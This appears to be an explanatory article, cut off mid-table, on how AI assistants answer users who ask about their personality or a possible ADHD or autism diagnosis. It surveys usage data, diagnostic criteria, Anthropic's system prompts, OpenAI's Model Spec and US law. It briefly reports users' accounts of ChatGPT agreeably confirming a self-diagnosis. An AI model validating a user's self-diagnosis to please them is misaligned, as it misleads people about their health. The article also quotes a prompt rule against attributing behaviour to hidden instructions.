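# How AI assistants should answer users who ask about their own personality, mind or possible diagnosis

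## What people ask about themselves, and the kinds of answer an assistant can give

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever the user writes. People use these assistants for code, emails and homework, and also to ask what sort of person they are, why their mind works the way it does, or whether they have a condition such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism. A psychologist asked such a question can request old school reports, speak to a parent or book a second appointment. An assistant usually has only the user's own words to go on, and it replies within seconds. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what a good reply looks like.

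### Four kinds of request

The requests fall into roughly four kinds, though people often mix them in one message.

A user who asks "What is my personality?" wants a description. Some researchers have built chatbots for this purpose, and *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes one that interviews people about one trait at a time. Its designers told it to treat the exchange like a talk with a friend over coffee, start with a set question, and ask a follow-up only if the first answer was vague. Users of a general-purpose assistant can ask for a description without being interviewed first.

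Some users want an explanation of how they think, and ask questions like "Why can I work for six hours one day and not open the file the next?" Such a question need not involve a condition, although some users already connect it to one. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr in which people who identified themselves as autistic wrote about using ChatGPT. Some posters used it to organise their thoughts. Others found words in its replies for habits of mind they had struggled to describe.

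A user who asks "Do I have ADHD?" is asking for a verdict. One poster in the same collection had ChatGPT write a long questionnaire based on official diagnostic criteria, and reported that it confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that the poster was autistic. Another warned against the practice because "ChatGPT is coded to agree with you". These posts show that people make such requests and what can happen when they do, but not how common either outcome is, since people with a striking story are probably more likely to post. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) describes such exchanges as often a single question and answer, which makes them closer to a web search than to a consultation.

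A user who asks "Going by everything I've told you, what am I like?" wants an answer based on their chat history, which the assistant can give only if it stores past conversations. People disagree about how much such a record reveals. For *AI and My Values* (2026), researchers asked 20 people whether reading a stranger's private messages to friends and family would let them know that stranger quite well. Eight said yes, some with reservations. One pointed out that a reader would miss body language and tone, and another said it depends on whom the person is talking to. The second reservation also matters for chats with an assistant, since many people start them mainly when they want something done or something has gone wrong.

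Sorting the requests is useful because they differ in what would make an answer wrong. An explanation of someone's working habits mostly succeeds if it helps that person plan the week, even if a psychologist would describe the habits differently. A statement that someone does or doesn't have ADHD can be wrong by published diagnostic criteria, and the user may act on it by seeking medication or telling an employer.

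### How many people ask

Hardly any surveys count these four requests. Most count related things, and their figures are easy to misread as answers to a question respondents weren't asked.

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which is based partly on anonymised ChatGPT messages. More than 5% of all messages worldwide concern healthcare. One in four of the service's more than 800 million regular users sends a healthcare message in a given week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. "Healthcare" here includes preparing for appointments, understanding a doctor's instructions, and dealing with medical bills and insurance claims, although insurance accounts for fewer than two million messages a week out of what OpenAI puts at billions. The company gives no separate figure for mental health or self-diagnosis, so these figures don't show how many people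 ask whether they have a disorder.

The main source on young people is RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the release for a survey that the US research organisation ran in November 2025. Of 1,009 respondents aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", compared with 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Weighted to the US population, 19.2% is about 8.2 million people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on the survey, adds that 42.8% of these users sought such advice at least monthly and that 63.3% had told nobody about it.

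Under that wording, a 16-year-old who asked how to calm down before an exam counts the same as one who asked about bipolar disorder, and someone who cheerfully asked for a personality portrait is not counted. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that the researchers did not ask which chatbots people had used or what the conversations were like. Of the 1,727 people they invited, 58.4% completed the survey, and those who didn't may differ from those who did.

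KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. Among those under 30, the share was 28%. The most relevant finding is that 11% of all adults, or close to 30 million people in the United States, had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a mental-health condition. Reading about a condition is not the same as asking whether one has it, however. Only 42% of those who had used AI for their mental health said they had followed up with a professional.

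Other figures run higher because they count different people or different periods. Wong (2026), in *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*, reports that 34.1% of Americans aged 18 to 24 have ever used a chatbot for mental-health support, while KFF asked only about the past year. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI use it for this purpose. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress, so the people asking may be in a worse state than the average user.

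The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports that more than 52% of consumers have used AI to self-diagnose mental-health conditions. That is a weak basis for an estimate, because it is well above the 34.1% of young adults in Wong's report who had ever used a chatbot for mental-health support, and KFF found that young adults are the heaviest users. Two other surveys cover self-diagnosis but don't give a rate for mental-health conditions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 25% of 3,488 US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, but that includes physical symptoms such as rashes and sore knees as well as poor concentration. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning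 to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% of 1,242 US psychologists had talked with patients who used AI to self-diagnose. That figure doesn't show how many patients do so, since it counts a psychologist with one such patient the same as a psychologist with thirty, and the 1,242 responses came from more than 22,000 invitations.

There is even less data on requests about personality. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages fall under "relationships/personal reflection", a category that presumably also includes quarrels with a partner.

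### Traits, labels and diagnoses

Users move freely between the vocabulary of personality and the vocabulary of medicine. The two measure different things.

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels or acts, and everyone has every trait to some degree. The standard model, the Big Five, consists of openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and readiness to cooperate) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). A personality questionnaire gives a score on each, usually by comparison with other people. No score is an illness, but very low conscientiousness can look much like ADHD to an observer, because both show up as late work and a messy desk.

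Neurodivergence is an umbrella term for minds that differ from the typical, as in autism and ADHD. It is not a diagnosis, and people can call themselves neurodivergent without seeing a clinician. Many who do so regard the difference as natural variation. For that reason, Ma and colleagues write "autistic person" and use "autism spectrum disorder" only when citing clinical literature. An assistant that answers such a user in terms of deficits takes a side on whether the difference is natural variation or a disorder, perhaps without its designers intending it to.

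A clinical label is the name of a condition applied to a person, whether or not a clinician has diagnosed it. An assistant applies one when it writes "this sounds like ADHD". The label is unsolicited if the user had not brought up ADHD or any other condition.

A screening questionnaire is a short test that picks out people worth assessing further. A positive result is not a diagnosis, which is a qualified clinician's judgement that a person meets the criteria for a condition and that other explanations fit less well. Weighing other explanations takes up much of the clinician's time, and a checklist can't do it.

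### The criteria for ADHD and autism

Clinicians in the United States, and many elsewhere, take their diagnostic criteria from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. The American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition, DSM-5, in 2013 and revised its text in 2022. The manual defines ADHD, in a passage Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan quote, as a "persistent pattern of inattention and/or hyperactivity-impulsivity". It lists nine symptoms of inattention, such as losing things, leaving tasks unfinished and avoiding work that needs long concentration, and nine of hyperactivity-impulsivity, such as fidgeting, interrupting and finding it hard to wait. The clinician records a predominantly inattentive, predominantly hyperactive-impulsive or combined presentation, depending on whether the person meets the criteria for the first list, the second or both.

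For anyone aged 17 or over, a diagnosis requires all of the following:

- at least five of the nine symptoms on one list or on both, lasting six months or more (children need six);
- several symptoms already present before the age of 12;
- several symptoms in two or more settings, such as home and work;
- clear evidence that the symptoms interfere with social life, study or work, or make them worse;
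- no other mental disorder that explains the symptoms better.

The symptom count is easy to turn into a quiz. The other criteria require a life history, which is hard to establish from one person's memory. Clinicians also check for ordinary causes of poor concentration, such as short sleep. Sex is a poor guide to diagnosis. Clinicians have long diagnosed males more often, but Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan review recent adult samples in which inattention is the core feature for both men and women.

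To diagnose autism, a clinician has to find lasting difficulty in all three areas of social communication: the give-and-take of conversation and feeling, nonverbal signals such as eye contact and gesture, and making, keeping and understanding relationships. The person must also show at least two of four restricted or repetitive patterns: repetitive movements or speech, a strong need for sameness, unusually intense or narrow interests, and over- or under-sensitivity to sensations such as noise or texture. The signs have to go back to early childhood, although they may not become obvious until social life grows more demanding. Some people hide them by masking, the tiring effort to suppress autistic traits to fit in. As with ADHD, the difficulties must cause significant impairment, and they must not be better explained by a general delay in intellectual development.

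### Dana's question, and four ways to answer it

Dana is an invented 31-year-old user who has missed deadlines for two years, since starting a remote job. Dana sleeps five to six hours a night and has recently become anxious. Dana's school reports were good. A six-question ADHD screener came out positive, and Dana has watched many videos about ADHD. Dana's AI assistant has stored six months of their chats. Dana asks it, "What is my personality, and do I have ADHD?"

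Dana's message contains two of the four requests, and the stored chats introduce a third, since the assistant could draw on them without being asked. Dana's facts also don't all support the same conclusion. The deadlines and the screener bear on the symptom count, and the school reports bear on the childhood requirement. The timing of the trouble, the short nights and the anxiety suggest that it may have other explanations.

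An assistant can answer in four ways.

In mirroring, the assistant restates more clearly what the user has said about themselves, without adding its own conclusions. It might tell Dana, "Your deadlines have slipped since you went remote, and lately you've been anxious and short of sleep."

In an independent assessment, the assistant states its own view of the user's traits or condition, which may differ from the user's. For example, it might say, "You come across as curious and rather disorganised, and I don't think this is ADHD."

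In a collaborative assessment, the assistant offers tentative interpretations and the evidence for them, and the user checks them against their own experience. The assistant might tell Dana, "The trouble began with this job, so the loss of a fixed routine may be part of it. Did anything like it happen at school, or in earlier jobs?"

Declining with a referral means the assistant gives no view on the question and points the user to someone qualified to answer it: "I can't tell you whether you have ADHD, but a doctor or psychologist can assess you."

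One reply can treat the halves of Dana's message differently, for instance by offering tentative interpretations of personality and a referral for ADHD.

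## What developers' rules and the law allow

What an assistant may tell Dana depends on its developer, the model Dana has selected and, to some extent, the state Dana lives in. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish instructions on how their models should behave. US federal law regulates software meant for diagnosis, and several states restrict AI therapy.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

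A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts before the user's first message. Anthropic uses one in Claude's website and mobile apps and publishes each version with its date. Willison (2026), a software developer who compares the versions, noted in April that no other major AI company published the prompts for its chat product. Anthropic's prompts apply only to its own apps, so a company that builds an ADHD coach on Claude through the programming interface writes its own.

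The wellbeing section of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), has no rule about diagnosis. Under the prompt, Claude should use accurate psychological terminology where relevant. If it notices signs that someone is unknowingly experiencing mania (abnormally high energy, often with little sleep), psychosis or dissociation, it should raise its concerns openly, and it can suggest a professional or a trusted person. Claude could therefore tell a user who had never mentioned ADHD that "this sounds like ADHD" without breaking a wellbeing rule.

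Six weeks later Anthropic added two limits. Under the 28 May prompt in its *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Claude "cannot diagnose any individual" and avoids claims about anyone's "mental state, conditions, or motivation", including the user's. Anthropic's reason is that Claude depends on what the user tells it and can't verify it. Claude also avoids psychoanalysing people or speculating about their motives "unless specifically asked".

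Anthropic banned unsolicited diagnostic labels when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. Under the prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), Claude "does not name a diagnosis the person has not disclosed" unless the person raises the label themselves. For example, Claude should not offer "depression" as an explanation of what someone feels. Attributing a person's state to a condition they haven't named counts as a diagnostic claim "even when phrased conversationally". Claude may still describe what the person is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist. The 1 September prompt, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), repeats the passage word for word.

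Anthropic did not carry the ban on naming conditions over to every later model. The 24 July prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) keeps "cannot diagnose" and the suggestion to see a doctor or psychiatrist, but it has neither the ban nor the sentence about avoiding claims. Anthropic added neither when it revised the prompt on 30 October and 9 November. The older Opus 4.7's revised prompt of 9 November, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), still has no rule about diagnosis in its wellbeing section.

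| Model and date of prompt (2026) | Claude cannot diagnose | Avoids claims about anyone's mental state | Does not name undisclosed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 16 April and 9 November | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | Yes | Yes | No rule |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, 24 July to 9 November | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Yes | Yes | Yes |

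Users can switch models during a conversation, so the rule that applies to Dana could change partway through. The rules may differ because Anthropic uses prompts to correct the faults of particular models. In its assessment of Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the prompt had largely fixed the problem. That doesn't show that Anthropic introduced the ban on naming conditions to correct a fault.

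The Fable 5.1 wording may not apply to Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which the November prompts list as newer models. Anthropic does drop rules between versions. For example, Fable 5.1 lost the earlier instructions against inviting users to keep talking to Claude, according to a summary in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026).

### What the Claude rules leave open

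Dana asked, "Do I have ADHD?" Because Dana raised the label, Fable 5.1 may use it. It still can't diagnose, so it can't say "you have ADHD" or, on a fair reading, "you don't". The prompt is less clear about answers in between. For example, Claude might want to say that trouble that began with a remote job fits ADHD less well than trouble since childhood. That is a claim about Dana's condition, and the sentence about avoiding such claims has no exception for users who ask. The words "unless specifically asked" appear two sentences later, in the sentence about psychoanalysing and motives. A strict reader would let Claude explain the criteria and leave Dana to apply them. A looser reader would take the later exception as a sign that a direct question permits a tentative view.

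Dana has mentioned being anxious and sleeping badly, but has not mentioned a diagnosis of depression, an anxiety disorder or insomnia. A clinician would consider all three before settling on ADHD. Read literally, the ban also stops Claude from naming any of them. But Anthropic's explanation of the ban is about attributing someone's state to a condition. On that reading, Claude could say "clinicians also check for depression and sleep disorders" but not "this may be depression". The second reading fits better with Anthropic's instructions to use accurate medical terminology and to discuss virtually any topic factually.

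The same distinction applies to the rule about mania, which is also in the Fable prompts. If someone seems manic without knowing it, Claude should raise its concern openly, but it shouldn't introduce a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder. It can follow both parts of the rule by describing what it has noticed, such as three nights without sleep and a sudden plan to sell the house, and urging the person to see a doctor soon.

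Fewer restrictions apply to Dana's question about personality, because a trait is neither a diagnosis nor a passing mental state, and Dana has asked for a description. An assistant therefore seems to be allowed to say "You come across as curious and rather disorganised." But "You put off opening the file because you're afraid of criticism" is a claim about motive, and it is debatable whether a question about personality asks for one.

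Anthropic is stricter about eating disorders. Its prompt for Fable 5.1 bars the model from connecting someone's restricting or bingeing with a relationship, trauma or life circumstance that the person hasn't named. The model can reflect back what the person has said and ask what connections they see. The prompt has no exception for users who ask for an explanation.

Under the October and November revisions of the Opus 5 prompt, Claude generally doesn't quote or paraphrase the user's messages unless asked, because doing so can seem rude. Several prompts, including those for Fable 5.1 and the revised Opus 5, also instruct Claude to avoid reflective listening that amplifies negative experiences. A reply that began by repeating Dana's account of missed deadlines, short nights and anxiety could violate both instructions, though asking for a self-portrait arguably includes asking for some paraphrase.

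Dana may never learn that any of these rules shaped the answer. The Opus 4.8 prompt tells Claude not to attribute its behaviour to the system prompt, on the grounds that users can't see it and that citing hidden rules would replace Claude's actual reasoning.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Unlike with a system prompt, OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec. It describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the 27 October version that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

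That version tells the assistant to avoid "providing diagnoses". How firm the instruction is depends on its place in what OpenAI calls the chain of command, which ranks every instruction by authority:

- Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- System rules come from OpenAI, and neither developers nor users can override them.
- Developer-level rules give way to explicit instructions from a company building on the model.
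- User-level rules give way to explicit instructions from a developer or a user.
- Guidelines give way even to hints, such as the context or the user's history.

The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, covered the February 2025 version, in which the section on mental-health discussions was a user-level rule and the section on regulated advice, including medical advice, was a developer-level rule. If the October 2025 text kept those levels, the instruction against diagnosing is a default that Dana might lift by writing, "Skip the caution and give me your best guess." Dana could not lift the rule on regulated advice that way, because a user ranks below a developer. A company running a clinical service on OpenAI's models could change both rules, subject to the higher rules and the law.

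So OpenAI discourages what Anthropic forbids for most of the models in the table. The instruction against diagnosing also doesn't by itself stop ChatGPT from mentioning a condition before the user does. For example, "Some people with these problems have ADHD, and others are short of sleep" mentions a condition without diagnosing the user. Fable 5.1 would have to leave out the part about ADHD unless the user had brought it up.

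OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which carries the same date as that Spec, describes related training. More than 170 mental-health experts helped OpenAI teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and guide people towards professional care. The company reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standard. That figure concerns people in distress, and it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT diagnoses a calm user like Dana.

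OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The chain of command is essentially the same. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and guidelines are still weak defaults. OpenAI therefore probably still discourages diagnosis, but the revision made many small edits, and the phrase "providing diagnoses" may not have survived. A designer who wants to rely on that phrase should check the current text.

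In the new version, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The passage is about wishes and choices, so it doesn't forbid ChatGPT from describing Dana's personality, but it suggests that ChatGPT should present a description as something for Dana to consider.

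### Stored chats and memory

Dana's assistant has six months of conversations to draw on. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's 2026 Spec has several new pages on using such context. The model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the current request or revealing private information. Where possible, it should use the information silently or work it in naturally.

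For an ordinary request this is sensible. If Dana has said they are vegetarian, ChatGPT can suggest a lentil recipe without explaining why. In a personality portrait, using old chats without mentioning them would hide the evidence Dana needs to disagree. The warning against overgeneralising is more useful here, since a few anxious messages before a deadline don't make someone an anxious person.

In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI also promised that personalisation in its own products, including ChatGPT, would never override any principle above the level of a guideline. Dana's stored chats can therefore change the tone or length of a reply, but they can't override the instruction against diagnosing if it is a user-level rule, which ranks above a guideline. OpenAI listed this promise with its red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the 2026 version.

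Anthropic introduced a setting in August 2026 that keeps sensitive topics out of Claude's memory by default. If mental health counts as sensitive, Claude may remember Dana's spreadsheets and travel plans but not her short nights and anxiety. Any description of her based on memory would then be incomplete, and Claude should say so. The setting may not stop Claude from finding these topics in past chats, because the prompts list "Search and reference past chats" separately from "generate memory from chat history".

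Anthropic's published prompts don't include all of its instructions on memory. According to Fable 5.1's answers to Willison in September, Anthropic adds the notes on memory and past chats in separate blocks, depending on which features are in use. Models can be wrong about their instructions, but this account fits the published prompt, which mentions the memory features without giving rules for drawing conclusions from them.

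### Users under 18

OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), they define how ChatGPT should give teenagers safe, age-appropriate guidance "grounded in developmental science". ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, and treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them like adults.

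These general aims leave the wording of a reply open. If Dana were 15, ChatGPT could still explain what ADHD is, but it would have more reason to suggest talking to a parent, a school counsellor or a doctor, especially since most of the young people in the RAND survey who had sought a chatbot's advice had told nobody. Under Anthropic's prompts, which are briefer on this point, Claude keeps the conversation friendly and age-appropriate if it suspects that it is talking with a minor.

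### When software counts as a medical device

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines medical devices partly by their purpose, and includes products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, infers that purpose largely from what the maker claims in labels and advertising. A company that sells a chatbot as an ADHD test is selling a device and may need the FDA's authorisation first. A general-purpose assistant that also answers users who ask whether they have ADHD is a much less clear case. Its maker can say it never intended the product for diagnosis, but that defence would be weaker if its advertising encouraged people to ask the assistant about their symptoms.

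Two FDA guidances from January 2026 cover software that is excused from some or all of these requirements. *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains Congress's exemption for programs that advise professionals. Among other conditions, the software must give its recommendations to a health-care professional who can independently review the basis for them. Dana isn't a health-care professional, so a chatbot that tells Dana "this is probably ADHD" can't use the exemption, however well it explains its reasoning.

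The other guidance, *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as apps for relaxation or better sleep. An assistant that helps Dana plan the working day and get to bed earlier fits within the policy, as long as it doesn't claim to diagnose or treat a disorder. An earlier version of the guidance listed a computer game that claims to diagnose or treat autism as an example of a product outside the policy. Both guidances state the FDA's current thinking and don't bind courts or companies.

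The FDA has also considered chatbots that work more like therapists. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental-health devices built on generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised by then. The FDA's papers for the meeting began with a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults whom a clinician had diagnosed with depression. Later variations removed the prescription and the clinician, which left the software to diagnose as well as treat. The committee can only advise, so the meeting shows which risks the FDA is weighing but does not decide whether ChatGPT may answer Dana.

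### State laws on AI therapy and false credentials

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts self-help materials and educational resources that don't claim to be therapy. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

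An assistant that explained the ADHD criteria to Dana would have a good claim to the exemption for educational resources. One that told her "you have ADHD" would come much closer to being a service that diagnoses. Its developer could reply that the assistant is a general tool it never presented as therapy, and the Act's wording gives some support to both positions.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 of 2025 bars AI providers from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental-health care. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do work that would count as such care if a human did it. That wording probably makes the second ban harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant than to a product designed as a virtual psychologist.

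Utah regulates mental-health chatbots but does not ban them. House Bill 452 of 2025 requires suppliers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and limits the sale and sharing of what users tell it. The law covers chatbots that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition. A general assistant might fall under it if users saw it as a therapist.

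California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and deployers of AI from using terms that falsely imply that a licensed human is providing the care, advice or assessment. The ban covers the system's behaviour as well as its advertising. If a chatbot with the persona of "Dr. Lee, clinical psychologist" told Dana that the screener looked convincing, its developer could be liable even if the remark was accurate.

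Private lawsuits, such as the one Rosenthal filed against OpenAI in October 2026, may clarify what developers owe to users who ask about their mental health. The complaint contains allegations, so it doesn't establish what ChatGPT did or what the law requires.

### Where possible replies to Dana stand

The table sorts five things an assistant might write to Dana. The first row applies to any assistant in the states named, and the others depend mainly on the developer.

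| Possible reply | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "As a licensed psychologist, I'd say this is ADHD." | Forbidden | California bars implying that a licensed human gives the assessment, and Nevada bars presenting AI as professional care. |
| "You have ADHD." | Forbidden for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, discouraged for ChatGPT | Both Claude prompts say that Claude cannot diagnose. OpenAI's 2025 Spec says to avoid diagnoses. How device and therapy laws apply to a general assistant is unsettled. |
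| "This may be depression." | Forbidden for Fable 5.1, unsettled for Opus 5 and ChatGPT | Dana hasn't mentioned depression. Opus 5 has no ban on naming it, and a tentative suggestion may or may not count as a diagnosis. |
| "Trouble that began with a new job fits ADHD less well than trouble since childhood." | Unsettled for Fable 5.1, probably allowed for Opus 5 and ChatGPT | The reply compares Dana's account with the criteria but gives no verdict. Fable 5.1 avoids claims about a user's condition. |
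| "You come across as curious and rather disorganised." | Probably allowed for all three | Dana asked for a description of personality, and the reply names no condition. |

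## Weighing what users say about themselves

Nearly everything an assistant knows about Dana comes from Dana. Psychologists use "self-report" for what people say about themselves, in conversation or on a questionnaire, and "informant report" for what someone who knows them, such as a parent or partner, says about them. The two often disagree, and which deserves more weight depends on the statement. "I've been anxious lately" and "I'm the least organised person on my team" are both self-reports, but Dana is in a much better position to know whether the first is true.

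### What people know about themselves and what others see

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) tested a model of who judges which traits best. The model predicts that people judge their own inner states, such as anxiety, better than others do, because others can't observe those states directly. It also predicts that others are better judges of traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves accurately on these.

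Vazire had 165 volunteers rate their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each volunteer. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) describes the tasks Vazire used to check who was right without relying on anyone's opinion. The volunteers took an IQ test and joined a group discussion without a leader, which showed who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech to stern experimenters about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders watched the videos for signs of anxiety such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

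Vazire summarises the results in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010). The volunteers' own ratings were more accurate than their friends' for anxiety and self-esteem, but less accurate for intelligence and creativity. Vazire had also expected friends to be more accurate about visible behaviour, but found no difference for assertiveness and talkativeness. Friends were generally too generous, but the people they rated highest tended to score highest, which was not true of people who rated themselves highly.

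An earlier study, *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008), tested how accurately people and those closest to them judge the person's everyday behaviour. For four days, 79 students wore a small recorder that switched on at intervals. Beforehand, they rated how often they did 20 everyday things compared with the average person. The people closest to them rated them on the same things shortly after the study. The researchers correlated both sets of ratings with the recordings. A correlation of 0 means the ratings had no linear relation to behaviour, and 1 means a perfect match.

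| Behaviour | Student's own rating | Rating by close others |
|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | .55 | .39 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Using a computer | .29 | .31 |
| Being at work | .25 | .35 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Average of all 20 | .26 | .26 |

The averages are identical, and both are low. A correlation of .26 accounts for about 7% of the differences between people, though four days of intermittent sound measures behaviour only roughly, and more recording might have raised the figure. For seven of the 20 behaviours, adding the close others' ratings improved a prediction based on the student's own rating, and for seven, adding the student's own rating improved a prediction based on the close others' ratings. Asking both is better than choosing one. The near-zero figure for attending class may reflect the wording, because students know whether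 they went to a lecture but may not know how often the average student goes.

Later research supports only parts of the model. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) tested 448 Austrian pupils and found that both the pupils and their classmates could judge creativity, whereas Vazire had found that friends judged it better. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates judged verbal ability accurately, and only the pupils themselves could judge how well they managed their own emotions. In one of the studies in *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships*, nervous behaviour in the laboratory correlated about equally weakly with self-ratings of neuroticism (.09) and informants' ratings (.11). That study wasn't designed to test Vazire's model, and people can feel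 anxious without looking nervous.

In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire suggests trusting people about their own mental and emotional lives when others disagree. An assistant can follow that advice for what a user feels, but should be more careful about comparisons and causes. Vazire and Mehl review research in which people construct false reasons for their own behaviour. If Dana writes "I sit in front of the file and can't start", the assistant has little reason to doubt it. But "I can't start because I have ADHD" adds a cause, which Dana can't observe any better than a friend can.

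### Symptoms and childhood memories

The gap between inner and visible states also appears in questionnaires about mental health. *The Application of the Adult Self-Report and the Adult Behavior Checklist Form* compared what Chinese adults reported about themselves with what people who knew them reported. For anxiety, low mood, withdrawal and physical complaints, the adults gave themselves an average score of 7.47, while the people who knew them gave them 4.10. For aggression, rule-breaking and intrusive behaviour, the averages were closer, at 5.67 and 4.53. So if Dana's partner says "I never noticed you were anxious", that is only weak evidence that Dana wasn't.

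High agreement between self-reports and informant reports can also mislead. *Is Older Age Associated with Higher Self- and Other-Rated ASD Characteristics?* compared the two on the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ), a 50-item questionnaire about autistic traits. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was .79 for the whole sample but only .46 among the non-autistic participants. The whole sample included many people with very high scores and many with low ones, and these groups are easy to tell apart. Most users who wonder whether they are autistic presumably fall somewhere in between.

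Self-report can be wrong in either direction. Sibley, Rohde and colleagues (2018) review earlier work in *Late-Onset ADHD Reconsidered with Comprehensive Repeated Assessments between Ages 10 and 25* and report that people who haven't sought an assessment tend to underreport ADHD symptoms. Someone who already suspects ADHD may overreport them. *Validation of a criterion-based screening and triage pathway for adult ADHD* lists both exaggeration and minimisation among the weaknesses of adult assessments. An assistant therefore can't correct for this by always discounting what the user says.

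The same source warns of recall bias, which matters because an ADHD diagnosis requires several symptoms before the age of 12. Dana would have to remember what happened more than 19 years ago. Most children lose a coat or forget their homework now and then, so someone who has just read the criteria can probably remember examples. Someone who was always distractible may make the opposite mistake and remember nothing unusual, because distraction seemed normal to them. A teacher's comment from the time avoids both problems, although teachers can also miss symptoms.

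### ADHD that seems to begin in adulthood

Dana's trouble began at about 29. Specialists disagree about whether ADHD can start that late, and the dispute began with studies that didn't have to rely on memory. The Dunedin study in New Zealand has followed about a thousand people from birth. Its researchers assessed ADHD when the participants were 11, 13 and 15, and saw 95% of the surviving members again at 38, according to *Is Adult ADHD a Childhood-Onset Neurodevelopmental Disorder?* The review *Childhood ADHD and Its Adult Mimics* reports that most of the adults who met the criteria for ADHD had not met them as children. British and Brazilian researchers found similar patterns. Some specialists conclude that ADHD can first become impairing in adulthood. Others suspect that the studies missed childhood symptoms or mistook something else for ADHD.

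Sibley and colleagues examined the second possibility by following 239 people who did not have ADHD as children, most of them boys. They assessed them up to eight times between the ages of about 10 and 25. At first they counted a symptom if the participant, a parent or a teacher reported it, and then they removed cases step by step.

| Participants whose symptoms... | In adolescence | In adulthood |
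|---|---|---|
| reached the diagnostic number | 97 | 47 |
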